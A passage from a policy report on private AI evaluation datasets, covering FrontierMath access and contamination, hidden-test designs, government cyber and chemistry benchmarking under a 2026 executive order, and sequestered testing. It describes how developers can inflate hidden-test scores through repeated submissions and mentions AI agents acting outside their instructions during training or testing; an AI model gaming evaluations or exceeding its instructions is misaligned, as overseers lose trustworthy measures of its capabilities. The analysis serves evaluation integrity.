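Epoch later published a more exact account of who held what. In the version of FrontierMath that it used until June 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 problems entirely to itself. If OpenAI's models had memorised the material, they should do better on the part that OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the two later posts on records give these results:

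| Model | Part of the test | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. Both findings are accurate, but the comparison is weak. On Tiers 1–3, the held-out part has only 53 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points.

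On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received, most likely because those problems are easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could completely mask a leak that raised scores on the other 28 by 10 points. Epoch could test this by comparing scores on the two sets for models from companies that have seen neither. If Anthropic's and Google's models show the same 30-point difference, it comes from the problems. If OpenAI's models show a smaller difference than theirs, that would suggest a leak.

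The question matters less for Tier 4 after OpenAI's latest result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version, which has 41 private problems, so the model missed one. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems in the correction. Even if all seven came from the 20 held-out problems, at least 13 of those remained and Astra solved at least 12, assuming Epoch didn't otherwise change the split. Memorised solutions from OpenAI's copy can't explain that, although the held-out questions had by then passed through OpenAI's servers several times, since Epoch typed some of them into the ChatGPT website. On its page for the new version, Epoch says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement.

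### What Epoch changed

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. Its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a different owner from the original FrontierMath. The problems are public, and as far as Epoch knew when it launched the pilot, nobody had solved any of them. Epoch instead keeps the verifiers private. These are programs that check whether a proposed solution works.

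In its pilot announcement, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI commits to granting access to the verifiers uniformly and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem. OpenAI was the only buyer by the full launch in July 2026, according to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, but Epoch alone owned the benchmark.

This fixes the exclusivity problem and most of the disclosure problem. Tuning a model against the verifiers is also less of a worry, because a real solution to an open problem is valuable however the model found it. The remaining danger is a verifier that accepts a solution its author didn't intend, and Epoch says it will report and fix such cases. The method suits mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check, but not tests of weapons knowledge, where a program that confirms a correct answer is itself part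 of the hazard.

Epoch AI has also tried making a test public. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. Solutions may later enter training data, so Epoch can drop any problem solved before the training cutoff of a model it is comparing, then compare all the models on the rest. The usable set will shrink as mathematicians and models solve more of the problems.

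### How other holders divide their tests

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its test puzzles into public, semi-private and fully private sets to allow for exposure. For ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, it published 1,000 training puzzles and 120 evaluation puzzles, and kept back two more sets of 120. It still runs commercial models only on the semi-private set. It uses the fully private set for the final ranking in a contest on the competition site Kaggle, in which entrants' programs run without internet access. ARC-AGI-3 has the same three levels. No developer gets a copy of either hidden set, so ARC Prize doesn't need developers to promise how they will use one.

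Commercial holders reveal less about their tests. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use undisclosed questions and marking thresholds, and Truong and colleagues describe Scale's updates as irregular and its external review as only planned. When Scale launched SEAL in 2024, it said it would rank a developer's model only the first time that developer encountered the questions. The rule is sensible because it treats a question as used up after one exposure, but it is hard to apply to a leaderboard that ranks each new model unless Scale keeps writing questions.

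SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks also from Scale, has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks for later checks on overfitting, and 276 commercial tasks based on the private code of 18 start-ups, according to Scale's 2025 paper. Scale publishes scores for the commercial part but not its tasks. The fixes for those tasks were never on the public web, which removes the main weakness of SWE-bench Verified. In the paper, the best models scored about 23% on the public part and between 15% and 18% on the commercial part. The models may have been familiar with the public repositories, or the start-ups' code may have been harder to work with, but outsiders can't tell which.

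| Test | Anyone can see | Developers can see | Only the holder and its contractors can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | 12 problems, scores, instructions | OpenAI alone has a large part of the private set, mostly with solutions | The remaining solutions, and some Tier 4 problems |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | All the problems | Any buyer can have the verifiers | Nothing that a buyer can't purchase |
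| ARC-AGI | Public puzzles, scores | Semi-private puzzles, only as they pass through a company's servers | The fully private set |
| SEAL | Broad task categories, scores | Questions, only as they pass through a company's servers | Full question sets, answers and thresholds |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, scores | The same, plus whatever passes through their servers | The held-out and commercial tasks |

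FrontierMath is the only test in the table where one developer has a standing advantage over its competitors.

### Wearing out a hidden test through its scores

A developer that never sees a question can still learn from its scores. Suppose a hidden test has 200 questions, and a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 40% of an endless supply of similar questions. Chance pushes each version's score up or down, with a standard deviation of

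√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. One version might score 37% and another 44%. If the developer submits all 20 and announces only the best score, that score will average about 46.5%. The winning version is no better than the others, and on fresh questions it would fall back to about 40%.

| Versions submitted | Average best score, 200 questions | Average best score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
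| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| 10 | 45.3% | 41.7% |
| 20 | 46.5% | 42.0% |
| 100 | 48.7% | 42.7% |

The table's figures are calculated as if each version's luck were independent, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If they share three quarters of the variation in their scores, the gain from 20 submissions halves to about 3 points, which is still enough to change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard.

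The developer can do better by using each score to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no model. In one version, an attacker submits 100 sheets of random answers to 200 yes-or-no questions it hasn't read. It keeps the sheets that score above half and reverses every answer on those that score below half, so that each sheet is right slightly more than half the time. It then takes a majority vote on each question, and the combined sheet scores about 71% on average.

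Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what each submission reveals. The holder announces a new score only if it beats the submitter's last announced score by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise the holder repeats the last announced score. With a margin of 5 points, successive scores of 40, 43, 41, 44 and 47 would be announced as 40, 40, 40, 40 and 45. The random-sheet attack mostly fails because nearly every sheet gets the same reply.

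The holder of a small test can't rely on the Ladder's theoretical guarantee. After *k* submissions to a test with *n* questions, the error in the leading score is at most about (ln(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3), up to a constant. This bound hardly grows with more submissions, but it shrinks very slowly with more questions. For 20 submissions and 200 questions, it is 0.35, or 35 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. The Ladder still helps with a small test because it reveals less.

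Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a different method in *The Reusable Holdout*. The holder compares each result on the open data with the result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the holder returns the open result, so the submitter learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, the holder returns the hidden result with random noise added. The holder gives a fixed number of these noisy answers, then retires the hidden set. A holder whose test has a public and a private part could adopt this fairly easily by telling developers only whether their public score holds up. This method also works best with far more questions than most tests of advanced models have.

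The ARC Prize Foundation estimated in its 2024 technical report that entrants in several contests had received about 10,000 scores from the same 100 private puzzles. Each score revealed very little, but the foundation thought the total was enough to make overfitting a risk, and it wrote new puzzles for the next version.

The best-known evidence of developers publishing only their best scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some companies withdraw scores they didn't like. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, whose ratings came out 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis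 and said that any developer could submit more models. That reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem, because the highest of 27 ratings is biased upward even if every developer can test as many models. Arena's questions come from its users, so the study shows the effect of selecting scores but not how a fixed hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use.

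Changing the questions between runs can also discourage gaming. Truong and colleagues review economic models of testing in which some randomness in the evaluation has this effect. In one, the person setting a reward says in advance that it will depend on one of two sets of weights, chosen at random, so the person being rewarded spreads their effort across everything that might count. A dataset holder with enough questions could get a similar effect by drawing a new sample for each AI model, although comparisons between the AI models would then be less precise.

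### Which safeguards can an outsider check?

If the parties publish a no-training contract, outsiders can check its wording, but they can rarely check whether the developer complies. They can look for signs of a breach, such as a model reciting an unpublished question. A written contract is still much better than a verbal one, because a developer that broke it would face a real legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. The contract should also say whether the developer may use the test to choose between model versions, or have people write similar questions, because a promise not to train on the test prohibits neither.

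Zero data retention is a hosting company's promise to delete prompts once the model has replied. A dataset's holder can check that the contract or account setting covers its runs, but neither the holder nor the public can see whether the company deletes the prompts. The promise also doesn't cover copies the holder has already handed over. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the holder can run the model without using the developer's servers. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company, Fireworks, for data security, but the connection was so unreliable that Epoch had to use a random sample of 100 problems.

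Submission limits are easier to verify. The holder counts the submissions, and if it publishes every score, anyone can see how many attempts preceded a record score. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and says it publishes all results regardless of how the model performs. The 2% score is some evidence that it does. A submission limit can't restrain a developer that has its own copy of the tests, because nobody outside the company counts those runs.

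A company can have a separate evaluation team keep the test from the people who train the model. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use when auditors handle confidential material, including separation of duties, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which files. They propose these controls for evaluators handling a company's model, but the same controls would work equally well for a company handling an evaluator's test. An independent auditor could inspect the logs, but the public would have to take the company's word that the test was kept separate. The separation also weakens gradually if the evaluation team gives the training team a detailed score every week, so the Ladder's limits on feedback would be useful inside a company too.

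A holder can give the developer one set of items for frequent use during training and keep a second set that it runs itself, rarely, with the developer's advice on the harness. This gives the developer almost all the benefits cited in the case for access. The holder needs enough items for both sets, and FrontierMath's 20 held-out Tier 4 problems were too few. It should also split the items at random and compare the two sets on models from developers that have seen neither, before it produces any score that people will want to dispute.

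## What do government evaluators and national security bodies receive, hold and disclose?

A government agency rarely has its own model to promote, so it has little reason to train on a private test or publish only its best run. The worry about agencies is that they receive material and share little in return. Developers give them unreleased models, contractors write test questions for them, and companies send them customer lists. Agencies mostly decide for themselves what to share with developers, allied governments and the public. In the United States, disclosure to the public fell sharply in 2026.

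### Why agencies get data that others don't

Only cleared staff can lawfully work with a question that draws on classified intelligence, even if a private evaluator has better biologists than a defence agency. Agencies also can't tell test writers everything they know about real attackers, so they may need a whole dataset where others could ask for a few items. The same knowledge makes an agency's own tests sensitive. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying a cyber benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. This reason would apply even if every technique in the benchmark were public.

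A government agency can also do more with a test result than a private evaluator can. Suppose a test reveals that a model can break into the billing software of hundreds of small hospitals. A private evaluator can warn the model's developer and the software's maker. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that confirms software flaws, decides which to fix first and distributes the patches. It also instructs CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, to issue directives that bind other federal agencies. If access depends on the decisions a recipient has to make, a recipient that makes more of them has a claim to more of the data.

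Developers are more cautious, though, when the body they deal with has the power to act. Pistillo and Stix wanted developers to report to AI safety institutes partly because most institutes can't punish anyone. According to a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, analysts think the order could affect release plans if companies fear that security officials will judge their models risky. When sharing is voluntary, a developer that expects a delay has a reason to share less.

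Legal authority doesn't make an agency good at testing, either. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director left within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

### What developers give CAISI

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI Action Plan.

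Under these agreements, the developer gives CAISI a model, sometimes before release and often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards that make a model refuse to answer also make it look less capable than it is. CAISI's staff then run their tests, in a classified setting if necessary. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. CAISI can test the model again after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

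A classified setting can also keep the questions away from the developer. If the model runs on government machines, or on company machines that only cleared staff can reach, an agency can ask questions that it could never send over an ordinary connection. How well this works depends on who hosts the model, who keeps the transcripts, and whether the developer's own cleared employees see the questions. Edwards' account covers none of these. (CAISI is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluation methods that keep data confidential.)

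Some of the results used to be public. For example, NIST announced that CAISI had evaluated several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities and does not cover biology or chemistry. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, but the order does not mention CAISI itself.

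The benchmarking process assesses models' cyber capabilities and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser, but not NIST. Read literally, the phrase means that the director sets the threshold. Commentators generally take it to mean that the director also decides whether each model meets it, and much of the later criticism depends on that reading.

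The agencies are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) interprets this to mean that developers may also learn the threshold. The text does not guarantee this, since an assessment could be a single sentence saying that a model can now attack a certain type of network. It also does not provide for sharing the test tasks.

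The voluntary framework works in steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

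Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the partners' stage has no time limit. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait well over a month before releasing the model to the public. Press reports often shorten the second step to a 30-day review before release.

Trump made the government's access to a model subject to requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but the only standard he set for information the government shares is "as appropriate".

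The order also can't be read as creating mandatory licensing or preclearance. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision. The order doesn't offer developers an appeal like the one intelligence agencies have among themselves.

### What the White House withheld

In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI until the order was complete, according to the report in the Hindustan Times. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally.

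These accounts, from unnamed people, suggest that security was not the only concern. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role and get more money. A halt limited to the 60-day deadline would have ended in August. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and they had still not resumed in November. By then the centre had become CAISSI, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

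CAISSI still publishes advice on how others should test models, but the public can't learn what the government found in its own tests. With the NSA and CISA, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). On 24 November it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the administration now requires in place of AI.)

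On 3 August a White House official told The Next Web that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies it would apply to, had already reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites Politico. They asked that developers be free to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and the White House agreed.

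Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without legislation. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported a White House spokesperson's response that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". The same month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

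The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The details come from the letter that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent on 30 October, which a small news site summarises in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

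| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cyber security information-sharing law, and privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners to AI companies | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same information-sharing law, and confidential business information |

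According to the index of records, officials were naming partners for early access to a covered model about five weeks before they finished the framework, so the system was probably running before its rules were complete. The partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This partly supports Protect Democracy's complaint that officials choose which customers get access, although the companies apparently proposed the names and officials cleared them.

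The office also told Protect Democracy that it could not release even part of a document. That is plausible for a list of names, but much less so for a seven-page procedure whose main steps Trump had already published in the order. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and officials could black out any benchmark details the framework contains. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

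Officials have since focused on the companies' own controls. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Neither step made the framework or CAISSI's assessments public.

### DualChem, a test built with the government

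Scale AI released the first test from its partnership with CAISSI in October 2026. The two had signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, DualChem, as 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis procedures, information management and other topics. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. A chemist might realistically ask these questions for good or bad reasons, whereas older tests tended to use openly harmful requests.

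Scale ran the test on about 30 models. They answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on either figure is about 4 points, so the best models really are better than the typical one.

The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use risk was, and they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. A government could use the accuracy scores to judge how dangerous a model is and the refusal results to judge its safeguards.

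Sehwag also said that Scale wanted to learn how much a novice gains from using a model. A score on 600 questions can't show that by itself, because a novice may not know what to ask or how to use a correct answer. To measure the gain, researchers would have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that Scale had withheld DualChem's data so that people could trust the results. FedScoop doesn't report who has the full question set. Scale must have it because it ran the tests, and Fenkell called DualChem another tool for the government, which suggests that CAISI has a copy or can ask Scale to run it. If CAISI has the questions and answers, its chemists can check the marking and run the test on an unreleased model in a classified setting. Otherwise, CAISI depends on Scale, which also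 sells training data to the developers it tests.

By now the questions have probably passed through several companies' servers too. Fenkell was right that no model had seen them before the first run, but he can't be as sure about the second.

DualChem is an odd exception to the halt on publishing. CAISSI helped to build this test on a national security topic, and a private company released a summary of how some 30 models perform on it. If those results are safe to publish, it is hard to see why CAISSI couldn't publish similar summaries of its own tests.

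### Sharing between governments

Britain and the United States have tested models together, and NIST's announcements include a joint exercise by UK AISI and CAISI. Evaluators in a joint test can each run their own questions on the same model and compare conclusions without exchanging their full datasets. The wider international network has mostly shared methods. It has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems, and its members agreed at their first meeting to share research findings, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", a phrase Trump's order also uses.

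Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to make that phrase more precise. She asks whether information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, she proposes that the two institutes share it with the network by default. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might share it with a particular ally. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case.

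Under one proposal, evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident and testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect framework for running tests, are clearly suitable for sharing. Results from tests on an unreleased model are not, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and make companies less willing to cooperate. Once the developer releases the model, those results can be considered for sharing case by case, although the developer may still object to disclosing the details.

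Thurnherr also puts detailed evaluation methods, including the tasks and the techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities, in the case-by-case group. Most private evaluation datasets would fall there, so her scheme gives the least guidance on the material most relevant to this report. Asking what the receiving institute has to decide would help settle these cases. An institute that has access to a model and wants to test it needs the tasks. Most countries have no leading developer and little early access to models, so their institutes could use the tasks only on released models. For unreleased models, they need the results and enough of the method to interpret them.

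Sharing one dataset with everyone also risks creating what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture", in which all the institutes rely on the same methods. If ten institutes use the same cyber test and its answer key has a serious mistake, ten governments will reach the same wrong conclusion and may take their agreement as confirmation. Two independently written tests would cost more but would be much more likely to expose the mistake.

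When she wrote, the two institutes were civilian bodies with similar roles, and she cautioned that her scheme would need frequent changes. The American institute now works much closer to the White House, and the NSA holds the main cyber benchmark. A classified test is harder to share with an ally than a private, unclassified one. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the framework. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

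### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. For the most capable models, that documentation includes the developer's evaluation methods and results. If this isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

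These powers apply to model developers. An organisation such as SecureBio, which builds tests but no general-purpose models, has no similar duty to give the Office its questions. The Office can therefore compel a company to provide access to its model but may still lack a good private test to run on it.

The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the classified American benchmark with the AI Act's public criteria for classifying risk. Under one of those criteria, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Anyone who knows how a model was trained can check it against that threshold, and publishing the threshold doesn't contaminate it as publishing test questions can. But it is a crude guide to whether the model can break into a hospital's network,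 which the American benchmark tries to measure directly.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

By early December 2026, information about the American arrangements was divided roughly as follows.

| Material | Who outside the government has it | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark and threshold | Developers and researchers may receive assessments | The order's description of the process |
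| Voluntary framework | Participating companies | A title, a date and a page count |
| Trusted partners' names | The AI companies concerned | The number of records that name them |
| CAISSI's assessments of models | Unclear | Reports from before the June halt |
| DualChem | Scale AI | Its size, its subjects and summary results |
| CAISSI's guidance on testing | Everyone | All of it |

The case for keeping the first row secret is strong, because both adversaries and developers could learn from the tasks, but it weakens quickly in the rows below. Londoño (2026) wrote *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation. He accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues that targeted restrictions could protect them without hiding the whole process. In his view, the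 government tests models so that the public can rely on a second opinion about a company's safety claims. If outsiders don't know the criteria or the results, they can suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and political hostility when they object to one.

Londoño wants the White House to publish its definition of a covered model. The objection that a developer could then aim just below the threshold is fairly weak, because limiting submissions would protect the test better than hiding the number. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a test of 200 tasks, and a model would solve 63% of an endless supply of similar tasks. It has about a 17% chance of scoring below 60% by luck. If a developer submits five versions, the chance that at least one scores below 60% is up to about 61%, depending on how alike the versions are. The developer can do this without knowing the threshold, as long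 as it hears whether each version counts as covered.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The comparison supports publishing results more than publishing tests. Designing a car for a known crash test still protects people in that type of crash, but training a model to fail known cyber tasks may leave the dangerous ability intact.

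The same report describes the view that moving CAISSI closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. This argument from the administration's defenders is reasonable, since a centre with $10 million a year needs both. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Publishing the assessments would help to settle this, since outsiders could compare them with other evaluators' findings. While they stay private, neither side can show whether the centre is independent.

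Agencies could also keep information from the public while sharing it with Congress, which has committees that handle classified material. But Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. An annual summary could include how many models the agencies assessed, how many they designated, how long each review took, and how often a developer disagreed, without revealing any tasks.

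The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts cannot catch errors in the test. On the literal reading, the director controls only the threshold, but the objection still applies because nobody else has to check that either. Tests have faults often enough for this to matter, as Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath showed.

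The federation's remedy is for the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as the MITRE National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cyber security, and their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. Companies could then judge whether they qualify, and the government could still keep the names of those it chose confidential.

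The plan would add time and cost, which the federation considers manageable. A bigger weakness is that the Pentagon sponsors these centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the centres would be less independent of the agency whose work they check than of the developers. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord have the reverse problem, because the developers will choose and pay them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says these auditors will assess whether a company's internal controls work. They could do that much better with private tests the company has never seen, but the accord's published terms, as the law firm summarises them, don't include any government test data.

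## Can a model be tested without handing over the dataset?

When a model runs on its developer's machines, a private test has to go there too, and outsiders can rarely check whether the developer keeps a promise not to train on it. The alternative is to run the test so that the developer never sees the questions. NIST, several research groups and, since August 2026, Google have tried versions of this.

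### What each side has to protect

Bucknall and colleagues describe outside testing as a conflict between the developer's secrets and the evaluator's. A developer guards its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and it may also guard the model's architecture, training data and safeguard details. The evaluator needs some of this information, such as proof of which version it is testing. The evaluator also guards its own questions and scoring methods, while the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and storing what it learns securely.

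The *mutual privacy problem* arises when a developer and an evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private. If P is the set of things a party wants to keep private and R is the set of things it needs from the other party, the problem exists when the overlaps P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer) both contain something.

Bucknall and colleagues concede that the developer may not need to read the questions. It needs to know that the evaluator isn't, for example, trying to extract the model's weights, and the easiest way to check is to monitor everything the evaluator sends. Another method that gave the developer the same assurance would remove this part of the conflict. But no technology will help if the developer has to read a question to dispute how it was marked.

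Current practice protects the evaluator less than the developer, because a company that hosts its own model keeps the weights and receives the questions. The evaluator has little bargaining power because testing is mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Bucknall and colleagues found that research proposals also favoured the developer. A 2023 design by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and others required the developer to approve all the evaluator's code, and several cryptographic schemes assumed that the developer could watch the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written legal requirement for testing could reverse the imbalance and put the weights at risk.

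Letting the developer watch may make a test more effective. After the evaluator ARC (now METR) tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's method. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers can instead give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators who work without the developer watching may waste time rediscovering what it already knows, but their work is more independent.

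### Five ways to run the same test

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) sets out five arrangements for running a private test and presents a platform that supports all of them. The arrangements differ in who can read what and whom the parties have to trust.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own interface | The holder and the developer | The developer | The developer, not to keep or train on the questions |
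| Published weights on the holder's machine | The holder | Everyone | The holder, to run the test properly |
| A neutral tester | The holder and the tester | The developer and the tester | The tester, to protect both |
| Trusted hardware | The holder | The developer | The chip maker and the software on the machine |
| Cryptographic computation | The holder | The developer | The encryption, and usually both parties to follow the procedure |

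Testing a model with published weights is simple and cheap, and a dataset holder that can do it needs none of the arrangements below. Most of the strongest models don't have published weights, so testing them requires their developers to agree to one of those arrangements.

### Sending the model to a neutral tester

In sequestered testing, developers send their model to whoever holds the dataset. NIST has long tested face recognition software this way. Companies submit compiled programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that it doesn't release.

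Its newer programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), extends the idea to many kinds of AI model. NIST (2026) published the road map on 24 July. The programme has one track for data providers and another for model providers, and a test goes through these steps:

1. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get, and a task to perform on it. Only the provider and NIST can see the items.
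2. A developer submits a model. It can read the specification of the task but not the data. NIST now holds both the model and the data.
3. NIST runs the model and calculates the score.
4. NIST publishes the score with its margin of uncertainty, and names the model. The data provider learns how well various models handle its data, and the developer learns how its model compares with others.

Anyone who accepts the evaluation plan and the participation agreement can take part. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, but in the early phases it picks datasets by how easy they are to add and how useful they will be. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the programme posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them, so a developer can't quietly withdraw a bad score, which some companies could do on Chatbot Arena.

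The first three tests are modest, and none measures a dangerous capability. One has 641 trials in which models interpret images from experiments with quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on images of human genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events in imagery. At launch NIST had results from only one model, listed as "Example Model 1". NIST warns that a score on these tasks may not carry over to new data.

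NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* commits the programme to protecting both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for unclassified material that agencies still have to safeguard. That may be enough for a company's commercial test, but the programme can't accept classified data, and the holder of a pathogen test would probably want stronger protection.

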